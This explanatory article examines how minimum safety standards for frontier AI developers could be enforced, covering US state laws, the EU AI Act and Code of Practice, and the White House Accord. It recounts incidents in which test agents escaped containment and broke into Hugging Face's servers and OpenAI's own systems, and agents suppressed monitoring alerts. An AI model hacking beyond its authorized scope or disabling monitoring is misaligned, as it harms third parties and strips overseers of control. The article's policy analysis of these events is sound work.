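# The reforms that a minimum safety standard for frontier AI developers needs in order to work

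## What a minimum safety standard asks of developers

A minimum safety standard for frontier AI sets the least that companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models must do for safety. It covers what they must disclose about a model's dangers and when they must withhold, restrict or shut down a model. The dangers are severe: help with making biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and a model acting outside its developer's control. Some standards are laws, and others are public promises by companies.

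By December 2026, several US states have frontier AI laws, the European Union has its AI Act, and six large technology companies have signed an accord with the White House. It is unclear whether any of this changes what a company does when the safe choice is expensive. That depends mostly on the arrangements for enforcing a standard, such as who can check a disclosure, who can order a halt and what a company loses by ignoring the rules.

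### Who is a frontier developer, and what is a safety framework?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. A law needs a more precise definition, and US state laws base theirs on computing power. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* describes the definition in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. A company counts as a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, a broadly adaptable model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Computing power is a crude proxy for danger, but it is useful because a developer can count the operations before anybody knows what the finished model can do.

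A safety framework is a developer's written policy for assessing and handling severe risks. The California law requires a large developer's framework to describe, among other things, the thresholds at which it treats a model as capable of catastrophe, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which anyone can copy to obtain the model itself). The framework must also cover risks from models that the company uses only internally. This requirement looks more important since July 2026, when a model that OpenAI never meant to release took part in a serious security breach.

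Laws often require a safety framework as part of a minimum safety standard, but each developer sets the level of caution in its own framework. The bill requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, and a California Assembly analysis puts a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The analysis also notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures, so a company with cautious thresholds and a company with lax ones could both comply by publishing a framework. A full minimum standard would also set a level of caution that every company has to meet.

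### Disclosing a danger and acting on it

A disclosure requirement is a duty to publish or report something, such as a safety plan, a test result, a risk assessment or an incident. For example, California's law, as quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, requires a large frontier developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. The developer must send this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it has given the office in writing. Sending the summary fulfills the duty, and nothing in that clause obliges the developer to stop using a model, even if the summary describes alarming risks.

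An intervention requirement is a duty to delay, restrict, withdraw or shut down a model when a stated danger condition is met. The best-known early example is the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments brokered and sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The second promise has the form of an intervention requirement, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, and no outside body could compel it to keep the promise.

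Disclosure takes staff time and sometimes embarrasses a developer, while intervention reduces its revenue and possibly loses it its lead over a competitor, just when the model is most impressive. A requirement to intervene is also harder to write down, because people have to run a test, decide that the result crosses the line, and give the order to stop. A developer working alone can find a reason to carry on at any of these steps, often a sincere one, since tests of AI models are noisy and the people reading the results want the project to succeed.

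### A voluntary standard: the White House Accord

The most prominent voluntary standard of 2026 is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of six companies. According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, they were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The approach has precedents besides Seoul. President Biden brokered voluntary safety commitments with a similar group of companies in July and September 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

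The signatories promised four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. The original text had no firm deadlines, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). The commitments got dates on 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies. The table lists the four layers alongside the milestones in the White House statement, as the broadcaster CNA reported it.

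| Layer | What the company promised | Milestone from 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor the capabilities and alignment of models in training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
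| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that problems are fixed | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

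"Alignment" here means, roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The News International also reports a promise to draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December. It describes the dates as firm deadlines, which seems a little generous for the board meeting, because the companies only "will aim to" meet that date.

The Accord does not fit neatly into the distinction between disclosure and intervention. The audit reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and the company has no duty to publish them or send them to a government. The company must fix problems, but none of the four layers sets a danger level at which it has to stop training a model or take one off the market. The signatories accepted something closer to a management system, made up of controls, people who check them, and directors who receive the results. Such a system can be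 worth having, but its value depends on what each company writes into it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method.

The Accord also carries no penalty. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump himself called the pact "morally binding". He also said that he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials. Crowell & Moring describe the Force's announced job as coordinating federal policy and writing a report within 120 days, which falls well short of policing six companies. The Accord leaves open turning its steps into law "over time".

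There is still a decent case for starting with a promise, mostly because it is faster. On 4 September, before the Accord, three state legislators who had written AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois called on the leading companies to negotiate their own safety pact, with third parties verifying it. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), the legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not see the pact as a replacement for government action. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told AP that the Accord balances regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety.

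His colleague Robin Jia, a computer scientist, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the year's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which researches internet policy, went further and argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. AP also observed that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had promised them before. This is probably the hardest point for the Accord's defenders to answer, because a standard that formalises what companies already do adds little unless it makes those practices harder to abandon.

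### When does a requirement have practical effect?

A requirement can be well drafted and still change nothing. For it to affect what a developer does, seven conditions have to hold:

1. The requirement binds, so the developer cannot drop it when it becomes inconvenient.
2. Information about compliance gets out of the company early enough for someone to use it.
3. Someone other than the developer checks that information.
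4. Someone has the authority to act on it, up to and including stopping a model.
5. A breach costs the developer more than compliance would have.
6. People and businesses that suffer harm can recover their losses.
7. The responsible body has legal reach over the developers that matter, and enough capable staff to do the work.

The condition about cost can be made more precise, and doing so shows how the others feed into it. Suppose that complying with a rule costs a developer an amount *C*, for instance the revenue it forgoes by delaying a model. Suppose that a breach leads to a loss *F*, counting fines, damages and lost business, but only if the breach comes to light (probability *a*), a checker recognizes it as a breach (probability *b*, given that it came to light) and an authority then acts (probability *c*, given both). A developer that cares only about money complies when

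*C* < *a* × *b* × *c* × *F*.

In an invented case, the delay costs $300 million and each of the three probabilities is one half. The chance that a developer pays for a breach is then one in eight, and *F* has to exceed $2.4 billion before compliance is cheaper. If all three probabilities rise to 0.9, about $412 million is enough. Better reporting, competent auditors and a regulator with staff can therefore provide much of the deterrence that people tend to expect from enormous fines. If no authority can act, however, *c* is zero and the size of the fine is irrelevant.

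This is a simplification, because developers also care about their reputation, their employees and, in many cases, safety itself, and companies do sometimes hold models back without an order. Deterrence also does little to prevent honest mistakes, so someone needs the authority to step in before a mistake causes harm. A fine paid to a state does not compensate a business whose servers were broken into, so recovery for victims is a separate item on the list.

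The Accord meets only one of these conditions, and only partly: it provides for an outside check, but each company picks and hires its own auditor. It is not binding, gives victims no right to compensation, and covers only the companies that chose to sign. Crowell & Moring note that far more companies deploy frontier models than train them. It is unknown whether those deployers will adopt the Accord.

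Some opponents of stronger rules accept most of this but object to the remedy. Baker Botts reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection and competition agency), has warned that large AI companies could use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that work as a "moat" against competitors. The worry is reasonable, since audits and legal staff are a greater burden for a small firm than for Google. Thresholds like California's reduce the problem, because the law doesn't cover a startup that trains no model near 10^26 operations. But a well-funded newcomer that wants to compete at the frontier would still face it.

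### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

One incident can illustrate all seven conditions. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long sequences of actions with software tools) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block such work. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents were looking for the test's solutions and obtained them from Hugging Face's production database. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype.

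OpenAI had warnings weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The company's technical report, summarized in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), dates the first to about late May, when an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. Over a weekend in mid-July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that 700 agents joined the attack.

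Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous agent system of unknown origin. The company had contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and begun assessing whether it had affected customers' data. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, where they could read 956 stored secrets, Sabin reports.

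OpenAI publicly identified its models as the source on 21 July. Until then, the victim and the police had gone five days without a suspect. OpenAI maintained that its security team had also noticed the anomalous activity. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* questioned whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis, and found that the two companies' accounts of how the models got in differed materially.

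OpenAI's response was substantial. It shut down the prototype and restricted access to it, paused some work on models, and delayed the release of its next model, Astra. It also tightened controls on its infrastructure, although this slowed its research somewhat. It worked with Hugging Face on the investigation, brought in the security company CrowdStrike, and asked two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behavior. OpenAI's report on the incident and the two by outside researchers were all public by 26 August. In its report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

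OpenAI took all of these steps voluntarily. At a hearing on 10 August, an official of California's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's law, according to Mission Local. In Lawfare, the legal researchers Arnold and Llerena took the case as evidence that developers need stronger duties to share information. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach in November, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

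The breach is also a hard case for the Accord, which came ten weeks after OpenAI's admission and includes a promise to stop models from hacking. OpenAI already had a Safety and Security Committee, a monitoring tool that raised an alert, and an internal team that saw the agents online, but the test continued.

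## Turning company promises into legal duties

OpenAI decided for itself how carefully to run the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Before asking how a law could change that, this section looks at how developers have behaved when bound only by their own promises.

### How well have companies kept their own promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic check on the voluntary commitments that companies made to the Biden White House from 2023 onwards. It used a rubric based on the eight commitments to score 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was 52%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

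These scores measure public evidence, so a company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how gets a zero, even though it may have reasonable security grounds for secrecy. The study therefore measures how far outsiders can confirm that companies kept their promises, rather than whether they kept them. This is still a serious problem for a voluntary standard, because customers and governments can't tell which promises were kept.

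A company can also withdraw a promise. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to contain a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and under it Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable, because a less careful developer may overtake a careful one that stops alone. But it removed the commitment to pause in a close race, when pausing would set a company back the most.

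In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure, isolated environments. According to Bonta, it went ahead with experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

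These are claims in an opening court filing, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. An internal policy is not necessarily part of a company's published safety framework, and this matters a lot for which laws apply.

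However, developers paused training or delayed releases several times in 2026 when no law required them to. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose own models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

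The GPT-6.1 decision is probably the best evidence for self-regulation, since OpenAI gave up a flagship release because of its own test results. The training pauses are weaker evidence because they came after models had attacked outsiders, while the press and several governments were watching, and each company decided how long its pause would last. Developers do sometimes stop voluntarily, but how they acted in a year of alarming incidents is a poor guide to what they would do in a quiet year with a rival three weeks behind.

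### Four degrees of legal force

A legislature that wants more than promises has several options, and they differ mainly in who decides what is safe enough.

| Legal force | What the developer must do | Who decides what is safe enough | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise within reach of deception law | Avoid misleading people about its safety practices | The developer | Public pledges, including the White House Accord |
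| Duty to publish and follow a framework | Cover the topics that the law lists, publish the plan and keep to it | The developer | California, New York, Illinois |
| Duty to have an adequate framework | Take measures that are good enough for the risk | The developer at first, then a regulator or court | EU AI Act |
| Detailed rules | Meet specific requirements, such as a set test or a set minimum of security | The regulator, in advance | Parts of the EU's Code of Practice come close |

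Most places already forbid businesses to deceive the public. If a company claims to test its models in secure environments and does not, that claim can break the law even where no statute requires secure environments. California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on such a law, which the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes as a ban on "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. California Attorney General Rob Bonta also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance. Florida had sued OpenAI in June. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accused the company of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressing internal safety warnings.

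Deception law is attractive because it already exists and can reach pledges that everybody calls voluntary. Even the "morally binding" White House Accord might have some legal consequences if a signatory publicly claims to have controls that it lacks. The amount of protection depends on the pledge's wording. For example, it is hard to prove that a company deceived anyone by saying it "will aim to" hold a board meeting.

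Deception law also gives companies a reason to say less about their safeguards, because a prosecutor can later compare a detailed description with the facts. And prosecutors enforce it one lawsuit at a time. Pusateri's complaint about singling out OpenAI is self-interested, but he has a point, because a judgment against OpenAI would leave its competitors to guess which precautions would have been enough.

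California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework, according to a California Assembly analysis. Because the developer must comply with its framework, the commitments in it become legally binding, with a fine for breaking them, as Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies. For example, a developer must describe how it prevents people from stealing or altering its model weights, and must then follow that description. The law also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

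A legal duty to follow a published framework is stronger than deception law, because a prosecutor needs to show only that the developer did not do what it promised in the framework, without proving that anybody was misled. But a developer that ignores its own unpublished testing manual has not necessarily broken its framework, even if the manual is stricter.

SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework without anyone's approval, provided it publishes any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, and it allows that kind of revision. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) described the state's existing requirements as focused "largely on the public reporting" of capabilities, risks and incidents, which seems fair.

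New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. The bill the state legislature passed in 2025 went well beyond a reporting duty by barring large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated removed that ban and brought the text close to California's law. Kodama and Chen find the two laws quite similar, except that New York requires a more detailed framework and faster incident reports. The added detail gives a prosecutor more commitments to enforce, but the developer still chooses them.

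With Illinois's SB 315, three states now have a law of this type. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law. It calls the state laws necessary steps but criticizes them mainly because none guarantees that a framework meets any standard of adequacy.

### How a weak plan can comply in full

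Suppose, for example, that a large developer publishes a framework for cyberattack risk. The developer will consider a model dangerous if it can take over a simulated company network on its own in at least nine of ten attempts. It will run this test once, shortly before release. If a model reaches that threshold, senior managers will "consider additional safeguards".

The next model succeeds in eight of ten attempts. The developer publishes the score, files whatever reports the law requires and releases the model.

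An attorney general would struggle to find a breach of a publish-and-follow law, because the developer kept to the threshold and safeguard in its framework and made no false statements. If a more careful competitor set its threshold at two successful attempts in ten, misread its results and released a model that had succeeded in three, a court could fine it. The court would have no ground to penalize the lax developer, whose model is much more dangerous. Any competent lawyer will therefore advise developers to commit to less.

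Publication still has some value, although it doesn't give anyone the authority to reject the plan. Researchers and journalists can compare the two frameworks and ask why nine in ten is acceptable, and business customers might prefer the more cautious supplier. This pressure works only if outsiders understand the tests well enough to see that the threshold is lax, and it is most likely to work on a company with a reputation to protect.

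### What changes when the plan has to be adequate

Under a duty of adequacy, a regulator can ask the developer to justify the number nine. The EU's AI Act broadly works this way. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate severe risks and to have adequate cybersecurity. According to Kodama and Chen, the safety requirements apply to every frontier AI company that has used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. This computing threshold is a tenth of California's.

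The Act gives little detail, so a Code of Practice explains how a developer can comply. Signing the Code is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among those that signed its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. A developer that does not sign must still show the European Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's one by one. The Commission warns in its guidelines that such a developer may get more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission expected signatories to follow the Code from August 2025, with enforcement starting a year later.

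The difference from California is clearest in security. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it protects its weights and then to do what it described. A signatory of the Code must set a security goal that names the attackers it will keep out. These must include at least outside attackers who do not work for a state and insiders, including a model trying to copy itself out of the company. A plan to stop only casual hackers would therefore not comply. The developer must then take measures that are adequate to the goal. The text is looser on government-backed spies, since a signatory must also include other attackers it should expect, and people can argue about whom that covers.

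The laws also differ over which dangers a developer must address. California and the EU both cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that escape human control. California adds AI systems that commit crimes such as murder, extortion or theft on their own. The Code adds harmful manipulation, which roughly means using AI to influence people against their interests on a large scale. ARI's blueprint treats AI systems that carry out AI research as a separate danger, but neither list has a separate entry for them.

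A purely detailed rule would leave even less room for dispute. It might require every developer to run a named test a set number of times, with a set amount of computing power, and to withhold any model that scores above a set level. The Code is mostly less specific. It requires that evaluators get "adequate" access to a model, and recommends at least twenty business days before release as a guide to what is usually adequate. It also lists what else evaluators may need, such as a version of the model with minimal guardrails.

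This would let the Commission find that the invented developer's single test run just before release was not an adequate way to assess the risk, or that its promise to "consider" safeguards was not a mitigation. The Commission would need people who understand the tests well enough to win that argument against the company that designed them.

### Who would set the floor?

ARI proposes a federal regulator that sets minimum standards for every covered developer's safety framework. The rules would cover companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These companies would have to address five areas: weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and models acting autonomously in ways their developers do not intend. For each area, the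 framework would have to state how the developer measures the risk and why that method is good enough. It would also have to state which test results or model behavior require the developer to act, and when the developer must tell the government.

The standards would come out of a repeating cycle:

1. Developers file their frameworks, and the regulator publishes them in one catalog.
2. The regulator compares them, together with technical analysis from CAISI, independent research and the findings of government examiners.
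3. It sets minimum standards that every framework has to meet.
4. In later cycles it updates the standards, and it may not expose the public to lower safety margins than before.

The lax framework from the invented case would probably not survive the cycle for long. If other developers showed that a threshold of two or three attempts in ten was workable, the regulator could make that the minimum for everyone. The regulator could also demand more than any company currently does, because ARI states explicitly that proven feasibility informs the minimum but doesn't cap it. This answers the worry that standards based on industry practice will be too weak because the whole industry may be doing too little.

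Under ARI's proposal, a qualified private examiner could eventually check whether a developer follows its own framework, but a private body would never judge whether that framework is good enough. The distinction is useful because checking compliance means comparing a document with what people did, while judging the framework means deciding how much risk the public should bear. An auditor chosen by the company seems like the wrong party to make that decision.

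The ban on lowering safety margins is harder to assess. ARI proposes it to stop developers, who can currently revise their own safety commitments at will, from weakening them when competition gets fierce. ARI would allow a technical requirement to be relaxed if advances in safety made it unnecessary, but someone would have to show that the public was just as safe without it. That could be very difficult with current methods, and a badly chosen requirement might stay in force for years. A partial remedy is that, under the blueprint, the whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

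**California** has moved in a similar direction. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Two months later, his administration released an 85-page report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond". The Government Operations Agency prepared it in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford.

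The report's central recommendation is that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Developers would have to meet them throughout training, development and deployment. Covering training matters because OpenAI's prototype did its damage during a test, before release. Other recommendations would add independent testing and an emergency shutdown power.

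California would divide the work differently from ARI. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed private verification organizations would turn the state's standards into test procedures. This makes sense if the state can't hire enough specialists to write the tests itself. It also gives the private organizations a good deal of influence over what the standards mean in practice, since even a demanding standard is easy to meet if the test is easy. ARI would start with government examiners, partly because it believes no healthy market of independent verifiers exists yet.

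It is also not quite clear how many companies the California standards would cover. The governor's announcement refers to baseline standards for "all AI developers", while UA.News describes duties for major developers of advanced models. The narrower reading fits the rest of the state's law. Which reading applies would determine how much the standards burden small firms.

One recommendation would give the state a standby power to cap research on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The state could use the power if the research became too dangerous, but the report does not recommend using it now. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page, calls for an immediate cap, arguing that it may be too late to act once the danger is clear. The report's approach requires officials to recognize when the risk becomes material, and the campaign's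 approach would restrict useful research while the size of the risk is still in dispute.

None of this binds developers yet. On 23 November, Newsom said that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). On 1 December he said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, but he didn't name them (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). State senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and his colleague Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development.

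Newsom also announced that he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could start administrative work before any bill passed. Passing the bills in a special session would let them take effect immediately. But a new Legislature was due to take office on 7 December, and Wolffe thought the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, was more likely than Newsom to call such a session. Becerra has called the report "a starting point" and promised to move quickly on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. The politics therefore look favorable, but at the beginning of December the standards still had to be written.

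No federal statute sets a minimum safety standard for frontier AI developers. Congress has several measures before it, including the bipartisan Frontier Act, and ARI notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. The companies want a law of some kind, but its effect on them would depend heavily on whether a regulator could reject a framework as inadequate or only check that the company has one and follows it. Under ARI's plan, a developer that met the federal standards would also satisfy any equivalent or weaker state requirement, and states could still set stricter requirements.

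### Rules or principles?

The drafters of a binding standard must choose how specific to make it. The standard can set a rule, such as giving evaluators twenty business days, or it can state a principle, such as giving them adequate time, and leave the specifics for later.

A specific rule is easy to check, and the developer knows exactly what it has to do. But a developer can follow a rule while defeating its purpose. If the rule requires twenty days of access for evaluators, the developer could give them a version of the model that refuses every dangerous request. A principle requiring adequate access would prohibit this, since such access is plainly inadequate. However, how well a principle works depends on the people who apply it, and a developer may not learn what it required until after spending money to comply.

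Rules also go out of date quickly in a field that changes this fast. ARI expects, for example, that more efficient training will eventually let models below the compute threshold of 10^26 operations match today's frontier models, which would leave them outside the law. It wants the regulator to revise the threshold on a fixed schedule and in time replace it with a definition based on what models can do. The July breach already fell outside the definition of a reportable incident that California's lawmakers had written only the year before. A more general duty to report any serious loss of control would probably have covered it.

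Discretion without a published standard has its own dangers. ARI claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If this is accurate, developers already face binding intervention, but they can't prepare for criteria they haven't seen, and the public can't judge whether officials apply them fairly.

The most workable design is probably a principle in the statute, supplemented by rules that a regulator can revise. The EU has roughly this arrangement, with a broad duty in the Act and the details in the Code, and ARI's cycle would produce something similar. Rules settle the basic precautions so that they don't have to be argued over each time, while the principle covers whatever the rules miss. This design depends heavily on the regulator's competence and speed.

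### The case against binding standards

The most serious objection is that nobody knows how to write a good standard yet, because the measurements it would depend on are unreliable. The Associated Press reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's discovery that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The complaint also cites OpenAI research which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If that is right, a legal duty to monitor agents effectively might require something that no developer can currently do. A weaker duty might be worse, because an unsafe model could pass an official test and everyone would then treat it as safe.

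Immature science weakens the developers' position too. If the tests can't show that a model is dangerous, they can't show that it is safe either, and somebody still has to decide whether to go ahead. ARI suggests that when people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, development or deployment should halt until they resolve the dispute. A critic can fairly reply that experts dispute almost everything about frontier models, so this rule could amount to a moratorium. How often it would halt work depends on how strong an objection has to be to count.

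A minimum standard can start with ordinary precautions, such as isolating test environments, investigating when agents reach the internet without permission, and stopping a test after a serious alert. These require no theory of how AI models think. A rule to stop and investigate would have applied to the alert that OpenAI received on 27 June, without depending on any contested measurement of the model's capabilities. Opponents' argument that the science is immature is much stronger against numerical danger thresholds than against rules of this kind.

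A second reason to be cautious is that rules go out of date, even when a regulator can revise them. Revision takes time, and companies build their systems around the current requirements. Staff who are busy with outdated tests have less time for new dangers. Emergency powers can help in the meantime, but they are a poor substitute for up-to-date standards.

Finally, standards can favor the companies that are already ahead. Andrew Ferguson's warning about a regulatory "moat" applies especially to a minimum standard based on industry practice. Under ARI's cycle, a leading developer that publishes a stronger safeguard can prompt the regulator to require it of everyone. That improves safety if the safeguard works, but it also lets a leader raise its competitors' costs by publishing practices it can easily afford. ARI answers that developers would contribute to the standards without writing them,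 and that only a handful of well-funded companies would have to comply. But a regulator that depends on those same companies for most of its technical knowledge may find it hard to let them contribute without letting them write the standards.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that a safer future is one "where power is broadly distributed", so that more people can help society withstand AI-driven disruptions. The Los Angeles Times reports that they compared this to making cars safer through better roads and the enforcement of seat belt and traffic laws. The comparison counts against any standard so strict that only two or three companies could meet it. But it also supports making the standard legally binding, since carmakers can't choose their own seat belt laws.

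## Getting true and timely information out of developers

A binding standard still depends on information that the developer has and the regulator lacks. If the law leaves reporting to the developer's judgment, the developer decides whether an event must be reported, when it "discovered" the event and which details to leave out. An honest developer can get these decisions wrong, and a reluctant one can use them to withhold information from the regulator without lying.

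Governments can reduce developers' control over information by requiring incident reports, demanding documents in investigations, and protecting or paying employees who speak up.

### Which events count as incidents?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It recognizes four kinds:

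- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

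This list is very narrow. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the theft would not be reportable until someone was hurt. Agents that break into a company's servers and read its files don't injure anyone either, which probably explains why California officials found that the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls the threshold a high bar and reports that advocates of tougher regulation want it lowered to cover more such incidents.

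Only the deception trigger applies without physical harm or a realized catastrophe, and it requires a lot of judgment. OpenAI, for example, discovered that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. The trigger covers this only if suppressing an alert is "deceptive" and demonstrates a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. The developer judges both conditions first, and if it decides they aren't met, the state may never find out that the issue arose.

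The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's whole text in May, contains the same four reporting triggers as California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the enacted law closely tracks California's definitions. Illinois therefore requires faster reports about the same few events.

Governor Newsom's September order asked for a definition that includes loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The EU's Code of Practice already goes further than the state laws by requiring signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, whether or not anyone was hurt. A good trigger for reporting would be a fact that staff can establish quickly,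 without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, such as a model having entered a computer system without permission.

SB 53's one alternative to relying on developers is to let members of the public report incidents too, so a company that suffers a break-in could file its own report. But the Office of Emergency Services is required to review only reports from developers, and reviewing the rest is optional.

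### When does the clock start?

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. If the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Illinois keeps the 24-hour rule but shortens the ordinary deadline to 72 hours. The expert group that advised Newsom recommended cutting California's 15 days to 48 hours, as CalMatters reported in November.

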